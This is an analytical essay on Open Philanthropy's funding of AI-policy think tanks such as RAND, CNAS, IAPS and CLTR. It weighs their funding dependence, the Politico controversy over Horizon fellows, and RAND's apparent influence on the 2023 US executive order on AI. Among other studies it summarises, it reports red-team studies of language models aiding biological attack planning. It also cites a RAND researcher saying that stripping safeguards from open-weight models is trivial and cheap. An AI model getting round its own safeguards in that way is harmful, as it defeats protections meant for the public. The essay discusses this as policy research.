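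IAPS is legally part of Rethink Priorities and has no tax return of its own, so Open Philanthropy's share of its funding has to be estimated. That share would be 85% if other donors gave $1 million a year and 74% if they gave $2 million. IAPS says that only philanthropic organizations and individuals fund it, not companies. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which checked an IAPS page in March 2026, lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and allied governments as funders. Because the two accounts disagree about governments, IAPS has presumably changed its funding or how it describes it.

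CLTR's accounts omit its turnover. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a profile of the company behind CLTR, lists 15 employees and £3.84 million in cash in November 2024. At a guessed £100,000 per employee, CLTR would cost £1.5 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's basic grant would pay 89% of that. Despite its cash, CLTR had almost no net assets, because its liabilities were almost exactly as large as its assets. The most likely reason is that donors had paid in advance for work CLTR still had to do.

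### A dependent programme inside an independent institution

The $6 million that Matheny gave RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in August 2024 was 1.2% of RAND's revenue that year. If the centre had no other income, it depended completely on Open Philanthropy, and that would matter much more to a researcher there than the money's share of RAND's revenue.

RAND publishes no budget for CAST, the successor to that centre. If its 75 people cost $300,000 each, a guess that allows for RAND's overheads, CAST needs $22.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $14 million would cover 62% of that if it all went to CAST, but some has gone to the graduate school and the China centre. Besides Open Philanthropy's funding, the only published grant to CNAS for AI risk in the sources used here is $156,770 from Founders Pledge. If these two donors paid for all of that work, Open Philanthropy's share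 in a single year would be about 95%.

A host think tank could try to keep funding a programme that lost its donor. In fiscal 2025, RAND drew $10.7 million for all purposes from the savings its trustees control. Replacing Open Philanthropy's money would take more than that every year, so RAND's AI work might shrink a lot without it, though RAND itself would easily survive.

It still helps somewhat if Open Philanthropy provides only a small share of the host's funding. The reviewers and managers at RAND don't owe their jobs to Open Philanthropy, so they can refuse to publish a report that flatters a donor's views. IAPS has fewer people in that position. The board of Rethink Priorities could in principle refuse such a report, but Open Philanthropy has funded Rethink Priorities as well.

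But RAND's managers may care about the donor more than the 2.5% figure suggests, because gifts allow RAND to choose its own questions and are scarce. Open Philanthropy's awards in fiscal 2024 equalled 73% of the $32.7 million that RAND booked as contributions (it may have booked some of the awards elsewhere). The following year, contributions nearly tripled to $96.7 million, and Open Philanthropy's awards fell to 13% of them. Unless 2025 was an unusually good year for gifts, RAND's president now depends much less on one donor for his freedom to choose topics.

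### What CLTR's match does

If other donors give CLTR x million pounds, up to the limit of 3, Open Philanthropy's basic grant and its match come to 4 + x. Its share of the pool is

(4 + x) / (4 + 2x), which equals 1/2 + 1/(2 + x).

If CLTR raises nothing from other donors, the funder's share is 100%. The share falls to 83% if CLTR raises £1 million from others, 75% at £2 million and 70% at £3 million, where the match runs out. The second form of the expression shows that a one-for-one match can never bring the funder's share down to half. To reach half, CLTR would have to raise £7 million from others, the last £4 million of it unmatched.

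A match is supposed to help a grantee find other donors, but it also adds to the original funder's contribution. If others would have given £3 million anyway, Open Philanthropy's share without the match would have been 57%, so the match makes CLTR richer but more dependent. If CLTR raises the full £3 million, the match lowers its dependence only if others would have given less than about £1.7 million without it. It seems quite possible that a group with 15 employees would have raised less than that, and donors who first give because of the match may keep giving after it ends.

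### Politico and the Horizon fellows

A think tank with a low ratio can still appear to serve a funder's interests. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the best-known attack on Open Philanthropy's policy work. Much of it concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a post in Congress, an agency or a think tank, and pays them for a year or two.

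Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. A year later Politico found fellows in the offices of the three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Other fellows worked at RAND and CSET, which Open Philanthropy was funding directly.

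Critics of this network say that its influence is hidden, that it serves AI companies in which its donors have an interest, and that it distracts Congress from harms AI is already doing. Any one of these charges could be true without the others.

David Skaggs, a former chair of the board at the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where they came from. But Open Philanthropy announced its grants, and Horizon listed its fellows and their backgrounds on its website, which Politico used. A senator's constituents could have found out who paid the aide advising on AI, though they might not have known.

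Horizon had a weaker claim to independence in its funding than in its conduct. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the project independently from the start and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He also expected Open Philanthropy to become one funder among several. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate nonprofit. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reports that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times that amount. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given it millions more. Open Philanthropy sometimes makes grants through that foundation, so some of this money may also have come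 from Open Philanthropy.

Politico's best evidence of hidden influence was about RAND. In April 2023 RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations, a detailed plan for licensing AI developers. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, that it was not a RAND report, and that they should keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the document wasn't final, which may well be true, and drafts often circulate in Washington. But congressional staff would have known where Alstott worked, so the plan could benefit from RAND's name before RAND's reviewers had approved it.

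### The AI companies

The financial and personal ties were real. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana the year before. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. At the time of the article Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, Matheny had just joined the trust that helps to govern the company, and Karnofsky was married to its president. (Matheny left the trust that December and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024.)

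Open Philanthropy replied that its OpenAI funding was a grant, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. These are decent answers to a suspicion of greed, but they don't address the possibility that people see a company's merits more readily when their friends and relatives run it.

The policy dispute in 2023 was about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. Raji has the stronger argument if small companies hope to build such models themselves, but the spokesman does if they mostly want to build on other people's models.

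Matheny, Alstott and CNAS's Paul Scharre all favoured licensing, as did Altman. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". On the main question of that year, the experts Open Philanthropy funded disagreed with a founder of the company in which Moskovitz owned shares. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were working to benefit his investment, although Anthropic might have profited from licensing despite Clark's opposition.

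The attacks have since come more from the right. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies about AI staff who had joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits. He named Moskovitz, and thought the staff might be shaping policy to benefit their funders. In its 2025 article, the Washington Examiner identified two Horizon fellows whose work had involved export controls, and pointed to a fellow in the office of Senator Jim Banks, who had introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

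The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows that Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House under the same law. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. The article's records, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, partly support his defence. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have been paying a White House official. Buchanan says that he followed all the ethics rules and has spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

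Horizon is more open to this criticism because it pays its fellows while they work for the government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. That would rule out almost all the work Horizon's fellows are suited to, since they specialize in AI policy and their funders worry about AI. A narrower rule requiring fellows to disclose their funders publicly and to the offices they join would answer most of Skaggs's complaint.

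### Present harms

Raji also complained that attention to human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would act on AI once and then stop paying attention, in which case any time it spent on catastrophe would leave less for these other problems.

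RAND's spokesman said that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk. CSET pointed out that some of its researchers emphasized present harms, and Horizon's fellows have worked on checking AI tools for unfairness. These examples don't show how much of the total effort goes to each kind of risk. Open Philanthropy does choose grants based on how they bear on extreme risks, so the critics are right about its priorities. Their prediction about Congress has been less accurate, since members were still writing AI bills and holding hearings years later.

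This is a disagreement about which risks matter most, and more donors or better disclosure wouldn't settle it, because even a fully independent think tank could choose the same subject and annoy the same people.

### Did an old name protect anyone?

RAND's reputation and decades of selling research to the government didn't shield it from scrutiny. Politico gave RAND more attention than CNAS, probably because a secretive email from a famous institution makes a better story. In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. Press reports had named RAND as a likely partner. The lawmakers questioned the quality of research in the field and asked how NIST would choose whom to fund.

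RAND cited strict rules against influence by funders, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions and has a broad range of donors. These claims are more believable from older institutions with many other clients than from a new group. CSET also said it had complete discretion over its research, but almost all of its money came from Open Philanthropy when Politico was writing.

The criticism does not appear to have lost RAND much business. Its contract and grant revenue was $426 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, although cancelled contracts could take longer to show up in the figures. A well-known name may therefore protect an institution's income better than it protects the institution's reputation with hostile politicians.

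The Defense Department announced in 2026 that it would limit ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a conservative website. The profile attributes this to a broader policy that also covered universities, and it doesn't mention AI money. It describes CNAS's leaders as former Democratic officials. A think tank that has access under one administration because of the former officials it employs can lose access under the next for the same reason.

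### Do donors change what think tanks write?

The best research on this question is about companies rather than foundations. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) linked gifts by corporate foundations to the public comments that companies and nonprofits send to federal agencies about proposed rules, and used automated text analysis to measure how similar the comments were.

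They found that soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule resembled the company's comment more closely. Long-standing agreement can't easily explain the timing, though a company might give when it notices a shared interest.

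These results don't transfer directly to RAND. A company wants something specific from a rule, whereas Open Philanthropy often isn't sure which policy would help. A think tank report also takes more work than a comment, and colleagues review it. But the study is a good reason not to treat a grantee's denial of influence as conclusive, since the nonprofits in it would presumably have denied it too.

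Donors can also shape a debate without changing anyone's mind. The Washington Examiner conceded in 2026 that donors often support people who already agree with them. If 20 of 100 Washington analysts worry mainly about AI catastrophe, and a funder pays for 30 more like them, their share rises from 20% to 38%. A senator's staff would then hear their argument nearly twice as often, even if every analyst is sincere and every report is honest.

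Most of the public evidence about Open Philanthropy looks like this kind of influence. Danzig had drafted his report before the first grant to CNAS, and Matheny cared about technological disaster before he had any of the funder's money to spend. Promises of editorial independence don't address this influence, because it doesn't require the funder to edit anything. Finding more direct influence would require comparing an institution's work before and after its first grant with work on similar subjects by institutions that got none. Nobody seems to have done this for AI policy.

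### When the funder leaves

Open Philanthropy has already withdrawn from groups that work on AI policy. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. In May 2023 the center organized a one-sentence statement, signed by executives of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By October Open Philanthropy had given the center an exit grant of $1,866,559. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* describes the grant as about one year of operating support.

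The Foundation for American Innovation got its first AI safety grant in June 2023 and its exit grant 13 months later. Open Philanthropy described the money as operational support for research and advocacy but didn't say how long the support should last.

Neither announcement includes a reason. Open Philanthropy may have expected other donors to take over, disliked the work, or wanted to avoid the politics. Other grantees have to guess, and a nervous one might conclude that conspicuous advocacy puts its funding at risk, which would give Open Philanthropy influence it never asked for. Sharing Open Philanthropy's worries clearly does not guarantee its money, since few groups have stated them more plainly than the Center for AI Safety.

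Both groups were still active in 2025, so an AI policy organization can survive losing its largest known backer. But they are only two cases, and they had about a year in which AI was attracting new donors. IAPS would need to replace about $5.8 million a year, and it refuses company money, which rules out some of the funders most able to provide it. At CNAS, losing the same funder would threaten one project. That project's researchers might be just as likely to lose their jobs as those at IAPS, but CNAS would still exist for the officials who relied on it.

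### Are there enough other donors now?

AI safety has many more funders than it used to. Rough public estimates imply that Coefficient Giving will supply a little over half of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2026, down from about 70% in 2025. Most of that money goes to technical research, so a think tank can conclude only that rich people who care about AI risk are easier to find.

Some of the new donors would raise problems of their own. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million in 2026, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI. A think tank that took its money could become less dependent on Coefficient Giving but would have a much more obvious conflict of interest. IAPS's ban on money from for-profit organizations would not automatically exclude the foundation, which is a nonprofit, but IAPS also refuses any money that it thinks might compromise its independence. Longview Philanthropy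 has fewer ties to AI companies, but Aird, who co-founded IAPS, runs its AI programme. Money from Longview would protect IAPS if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about funding it, but would do less to persuade a sceptical senator that IAPS had support outside a small circle.

Other donors are arriving, but Coefficient Giving isn't necessarily giving less to the groups it likes. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger donations to Epoch, a young research organization that tracks trends in AI. Coefficient Giving gave it about $8.6 million in 2025 and has given it $26.1 million so far in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. Epoch isn't a Washington think tank, and the October grant may cover several years. Still, its main funder is giving more just as alternatives appear, and a grantee in that position has little reason to spend time seeking new donors.

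Coefficient Giving also advises other philanthropists, which makes the dependence ratio a less reliable measure of independence. Suppose five donors each pay a fifth of a think tank's budget, and all five follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations. The think tank's dependence ratio for each donor is 20%, the same as CNAS's for Open Philanthropy, but it could lose its whole budget after one bad review by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker.

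## Will the think tank work on what the funder cares about?

A grantmaker's decision to renew a think tank's funding depends partly on whether the last grant went to the right problem. For Open Philanthropy, that problem is catastrophe from transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser pointed out that even narrow systems could qualify, for example if the United States and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and this accidentally caused a large war. A paper on AI in nuclear forces can therefore be what the funder wants even if it never mentions superintelligence.

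He also expected much of the work he funded to deal with more immediate issues, as long as it had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome. He knew that few people in AI governance shared his focus, and he thought their reasons were understandable, since the risks were speculative and further off than most institutions plan for.

### What agreement is worth

In 2020 Muehlhauser had no list of policies for a grantee to agree with, because his team was unsure whether a policy would do good or harm if it succeeded, a problem known as sign uncertainty. The team was as unsure about speeding up AI development as it was about regulation. Faster development might produce growth, which would make politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to make the systems safe.

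A like-minded think tank is worth less to a funder who is unsure whether a policy would help. As a simplified example, suppose a policy is equally likely, in the funder's view, to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. A think tank that gets the policy adopted is worth nothing on average. A think tank that finds out in advance whether the policy would help is worth 50, because half the time officials adopt a good policy and gain 100 units, and half the time they drop a bad one and end up at zero.

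Now suppose the funder becomes 80% confident that the policy helps. Getting it adopted is worth 80 − 20 = 60. Perfect research beforehand would raise that to 80, adding only 20. The funder's greater confidence therefore makes agreement much more valuable and open-ended inquiry less valuable.

Open Philanthropy has gone some way towards saying which policy work it wants. Berger and Oehlsen list kinds of work they value, including proposals, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, to make large AI developers adopt certain safety practices. They are sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. But they also say they are substantially uncertain about which policies will help, and in 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that most of his team's money had gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, because the team was unsure what could be done about the risks.

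The 20 units in this calculation depend on the funder's own confidence, so an overconfident funder will undervalue research that might correct its views.

### Two ways for money to miss

A grant can fail to buy the work a funder wants even if the think tank spends every dollar honestly.

The first way is low additionality. Suppose a think tank planned to spend $1.5 million of its own money on AI research next year. It then receives a $5 million grant for AI research and moves its own $1.5 million to a project on Taiwan. The think tank does $5 million worth of AI research, as promised, but only $3.5 million of it is new, and the other $1.5 million of the grant has in effect paid for the Taiwan project.

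Second, a team hired to study AI may turn to other subjects, such as military purchasing or jobs. That research could be excellent but do little about the risks the funder has in mind.

The two losses multiply. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic and don't estimate what happens at any real think tank.

| | Established institution | New organization |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $5 million | $5 million |
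| Additionality | 70% | 100% |
| Share of the new work on target | 50% | 90% |
| Wanted work bought | $1.75 million | $4.5 million |

Funding the established think tank is the better choice only if a dollar of the work the funder wants has more than about 2.6 times the effect there that it has at the new group (4.5 divided by 1.75). The think tank could meet this threshold if effect rose in proportion to the number of officials who read a report and its famous name attracted three readers for every one the new group attracted.

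The answer is also sensitive to the guesses. If a project grant with a well-chosen subject raised the established institution's on-target share from 50% to 90%, the same $5 million would buy $3.15 million of wanted work, and the institution would need only about 1.4 times the effect. This is a good argument for restricting grants to older think tanks, as Open Philanthropy did at CNAS. (It did the opposite at RAND, where it relied on Jason Matheny to share its priorities.)

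The new group's 100% additionality may be the least realistic of these figures, because a young organization can have other donors too, as CLTR did. If the new group's additionality were also 70%, the established institution would need 1.8 times the effect.

Nobody has published real values for these percentages. RAND's additionality was probably high at first, because few of its government clients were asking about AI catastrophe in early 2023. It has probably fallen as other money has arrived. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), for instance, a Federation of American Scientists paper, came out of a roundtable held with the Future of Life Institute, which had funded the federation's AI project.

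### Two papers on biological weapons

Work on a topic the funder cares about can still reach a conclusion the funder dislikes. Berger and Oehlsen describe disagreement among grantees as "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They say Open Philanthropy gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. Their other example is the pair of conflicting papers on AI and biological attack.

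RAND published the reassuring paper, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 12 teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan.

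Four biologists and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. A plan with a 9 and a 1 gets 3 instead of 5. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with a language model and those written without one.

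That result is weaker than it sounds. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants. He also thought RAND overstated the result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the experiment tested only planning. One extra team, whose members knew language models well but had no biological or operational experience, scored almost twice as high as the ordinary teams in its scenario. A team's membership therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model, and differences that large between teams could easily hide a modest effect of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low.

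Mouton and his co-authors were careful about most of this. They limited their finding to the models of summer 2023, said they hadn't measured how far those models were from being useful to an attacker, and wanted a future study to use more teams.

Berger and Oehlsen don't name the alarming paper, but their description closely matches the abstract of *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or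 no laboratory training.

The students' hour with a chatbot doesn't show what they would have found in an hour with a search engine. The Center for AI Safety campaigns about extinction, yet its *Reassessing AI and Biorisk* reports the objection that the same information was available in textbooks and online, and calls it fair.

The papers conflict less than Berger and Oehlsen suggest. A chatbot can give a novice dangerous information, as the MIT students found, and still add little to what a determined team can find online, as RAND's teams found. The papers are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy funds groups that reach different conclusions, though they help little in deciding which conclusion is right.

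Funding a group also doesn't mean funding each of its papers. RAND's report lists its funding as gifts from supporters and RAND's own income, without naming a donor. It thanks Matheny for emphasizing the importance of research on AI and biological risks, but his enthusiasm evidently didn't lead to an alarming result. Open Philanthropy didn't punish RAND for that result, and gave it another $13.5 million in the eight months after the report came out.

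RAND's study is a clear counterexample to one of the harsher criticisms of Open Philanthropy. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the supposed dangers of openly released models, accuses the funder of paying for research that will give the same result whatever the facts are. The essay has a better, narrower complaint, which is that the evidence in one policy paper came from a single experiment without a control group, apart from statements by Anthropic that outsiders couldn't check. A funder can tolerate disagreement and still pay for weak studies that policy papers then cite as if they were strong.

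In 2024, Muehlhauser went further than Berger and Oehlsen. He wrote that his team had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He added that grantees often advocated different, sometimes nearly opposite, policies. He doesn't name most of the people who disagreed, so the number is hard to check. But his team knew little about which policies would help, so funding people with such varied views was a sensible way to spend the money.

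### RAND changes its answer

RAND researchers were much more worried in later work. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the idea that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. The researchers questioned three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate instructions. They warn that safety tests that assume tacit knowledge is necessary may create a false sense of security.

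Another analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio complicates this. It used transcripts from a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the analysts found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the novices' only obstacle. The two findings may be compatible, since an expert knows which questions to ask and can recognize a bad answer. Still, RAND's work contains several views of the danger.

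RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) opens with a former weapons inspector who took a box of test tubes to a White House office building in 2023 to show officials what a chatbot had helped him plan. The commentary presents this as a powerful message about how fast AI had collapsed the barriers to biological weapons, but RAND's own experiment, on models from the summer of 2023, had found no measurable effect.

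Open Philanthropy can't rely on RAND for a steady message, which would matter a good deal if it wanted to run a campaign. But a funder that wants to find out how large the danger is should be pleased that RAND's researchers keep contradicting each other.

### What RAND, CNAS and IAPS have worked on since 2025

By August 2026 RAND had moved from measuring the danger to proposing safeguards. RAND (2026) set out nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks:

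- three to restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools
- one to expand the screening of customers and products for biological precursors
- three to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks
- two to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs

The reasoning is that different obstacles work against different attackers. Cutting off materials may stop a lone amateur, but a state programme can get around most barriers and is more likely to be deterred by the risk of being caught.

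RAND also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Steph Guerra, who leads this work, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the models were about as capable as the leading closed ones and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that the whole path is hard to test. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she proposes tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse, so that legitimate scientists could still use it.

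All of this closely fits Open Philanthropy's priorities. Berger and Oehlsen list AI-designed bioweapons first among the dangers, and they include tamper-resistant safeguards in the research they value.

CNAS has focused on a different part of the list. Its publications on nuclear and autonomous weapons directly address the funder's fear that rapid military change could accidentally escalate a crisis. The nuclear work also matches Muehlhauser's example of how a limited system could do enormous harm. Its work on China is harder to classify, because a paper on China may be about avoiding a war or winning a race.

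Of the three, IAPS comes closest to the funder's worry about losing control of AI agents, because it studies the security of the most advanced systems and how to steer automated AI research towards safety. It is also the only one whose whole staff works on such questions, so the share of its work that the funder cares about should be the highest, as in the invented example. But the gap between a new group and a well-chosen programme at an old institution looks smaller than the example's 90% against 50%, because RAND's biosecurity team and CNAS's nuclear work are about as relevant as anything IAPS does.

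### Does security work become rivalry with China?

People who worry about AI catastrophe have a deeper objection to funding security institutions, which is that they can work on the right subject and give the wrong advice. Defence officials naturally ask what happens if a rival gets a technology first, and a think tank that wants their attention will answer that question. It will then treat China's progress as the danger, and recommend faster American development and limits on China's supply of chips. Safety rules that slow American companies will start to look like they help China.

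If the main danger is that people lose control of advanced AI, it matters much less who builds it first, and a race leaves both countries less time to make it safe. An institution's credibility would then also increase the harm done by bad advice. In the example above, RAND's name might give each dollar of work 2.6 times the effect, including work that gives harmful advice. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about technological superiority when it first funded CSET.

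One reply is that the funder partly agrees with the security institutions. Berger and Oehlsen think it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries", so work on competition with China doesn't divert their money. This settles whether the think tanks are aligned with the funder, but it doesn't address the critics' worry that the funder itself is wrong. In 2020 Muehlhauser treated the effect of faster AI development as an open question, and a lead over China helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to proceed carefully.

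A better reply is that the language of rivalry can get safety measures through Congress. The federal bill that Berger and Oehlsen praise for its safety requirements is called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Security institutions also don't always recommend that the United States act alone. RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if it does, and CNAS used an early grant to bring Chinese and Russian experts into a working group on military AI.

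The objection is serious, but it doesn't favour new organizations much. IAPS, which is new, also writes about competing with adversaries and works on export controls. Policymakers in Washington reward that language no matter who uses it. Although established think tanks have probably had longer to absorb it, new organizations need it more to get meetings.

### The donors' reputation

Other critics think the funder's concern for its reputation narrows what grantees will say. This criticism is best supported on party politics. Some claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre. Muehlhauser rejected that claim in 2024 but confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI.

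He replied that his team regularly recommended such groups to other donors, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them, but he thought there were too few promising groups. He also pointed out that Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that engages Republicans, including Horizon's fellowships.

But Muehlhauser also said those other donors decline most of his team's recommendations. Someone thinking of starting a conservative AI think tank could reasonably conclude that the largest donor wouldn't fund them and the others might not either, and do something else. So the donors' preferences may be partly causing the shortage of promising groups. The shortage came at a bad time, because he was writing just before Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress.

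The charge that grantees must go easy on AI companies is weaker. Muehlhauser wrote that the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that his grantees criticized them too rarely. It would be odd for him to drop a think tank for saying the same thing. A think tank might still hold back for fear of displeasing the donors behind Good Ventures, since his approval doesn't guarantee theirs.

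An established think tank can act more independently of any one funder. CNAS can hire a Republican to write about AI and pay for it with another funder's money. IAPS could hire the same person, but it would have to consider how its main donor might react, even if the donor turned out not to mind.

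## Which route has influenced policy, and how quickly?

A think tank can study the right problem and write freely about it without influencing policy, and it is hard to tell when this has happened. By the time an idea becomes law, many groups have usually pushed for it. Officials rarely name the memo that persuaded them, and some wanted the policy before they read any memo. The groups also have good reason to claim success, since donors read their claims.

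*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article by Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked for a large foundation, describes the difficulty of judging advocacy by its results. It compares two campaigns in Congress, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Supporters of each had worked for a decade or more, with plenty of money. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". Anyone who judged the campaigns only by their results would have advised later campaigns to copy the one for health care reform.

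"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy," by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, advises funders to stop grading single projects and instead make a range of grants and judge them together over as long a period as they can. It also advises them to evaluate the organizations themselves, asking whether each one adapts when politics changes and whether officials take it seriously. It compares the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from biased sources.

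Much of this is sensible, but it fits a little too conveniently with Open Philanthropy's existing preference for betting on people it trusts. An evaluator who relies on judgement has few ways to find out that the judgement is bad. Teles and Schmitt warn that leaders with close personal links tend to rate each other too generously, and several of the people in the cases below have worked together for years. Individual cases are therefore still worth checking, even if none of them can settle much.

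### How to trace an idea

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to study single cases. The researcher follows an idea from a document to a meeting to the text of a law, and at each step looks for evidence that would be surprising if the think tank had played no part.

A report that appeared after officials had written a rule can't have caused the rule, but appearing earlier proves very little. A shared subject is weak evidence of influence, because a report and a law can both be responses to the same news. Shared wording or a shared number is better evidence. An email in which an official asks a researcher for a paragraph that then appears in the rule would nearly prove influence.

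Showing that a grant influenced policy, and how quickly, requires the dates of the grant, the work it funded and the policy action, along with some evidence connecting them and a list of other possible explanations. RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI comes closest to meeting these requirements.

### RAND and the executive order of 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. Forty-one days earlier, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) had recommended six measures to a Senate subcommittee, speaking for himself rather than for RAND. Several of them resemble provisions in the order (Federal Register, 2023).

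| Alstott's testimony | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report to the government | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second must report to the government |
| Cluster owners must know who is running very large computations | The Commerce Department must propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs |
| Developers must secure models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers must report how they secure models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
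| An independent assessor reviews each model and could hold back its release | Developers must report the results of safety tests |

(An operation is one step of arithmetic. A cluster at the order's limit, running flat out, would perform 10^26 of them in about 12 days.)

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny in September 2024 that the order captured all six recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He overstated the match. Alstott wanted a review like the one the Federal Aviation Administration gives a rocket launch, which can stop the launch, but the order only gave companies more paperwork. Its limit for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, was also looser. A leading chip of 2023 performed one to two thousand trillion operations per second, so the limit corresponds to 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or five to ten times Alstott's figure.

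The most striking match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the number 10^26, but it is weak evidence that RAND supplied the threshold. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more computing than any AI system had used so far, so anyone who wanted a round number just above the existing models would have chosen it too. Suppose the probability that RAND supplied the threshold was 50% before considering the match. If the numbers would almost certainly match had RAND supplied it, and would match a third of the time otherwise, which is a guess, the match raises that probability to 75%. The order also sets a lower threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Alstott's testimony doesn't mention it, so either other people contributed or RAND offered more in private.

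Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had privately contributed a good deal. According to Cruz's summary, a senior information scientist (Alstott's job title) and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the safety section. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter about the story, also mentions a wave of concern inside RAND.

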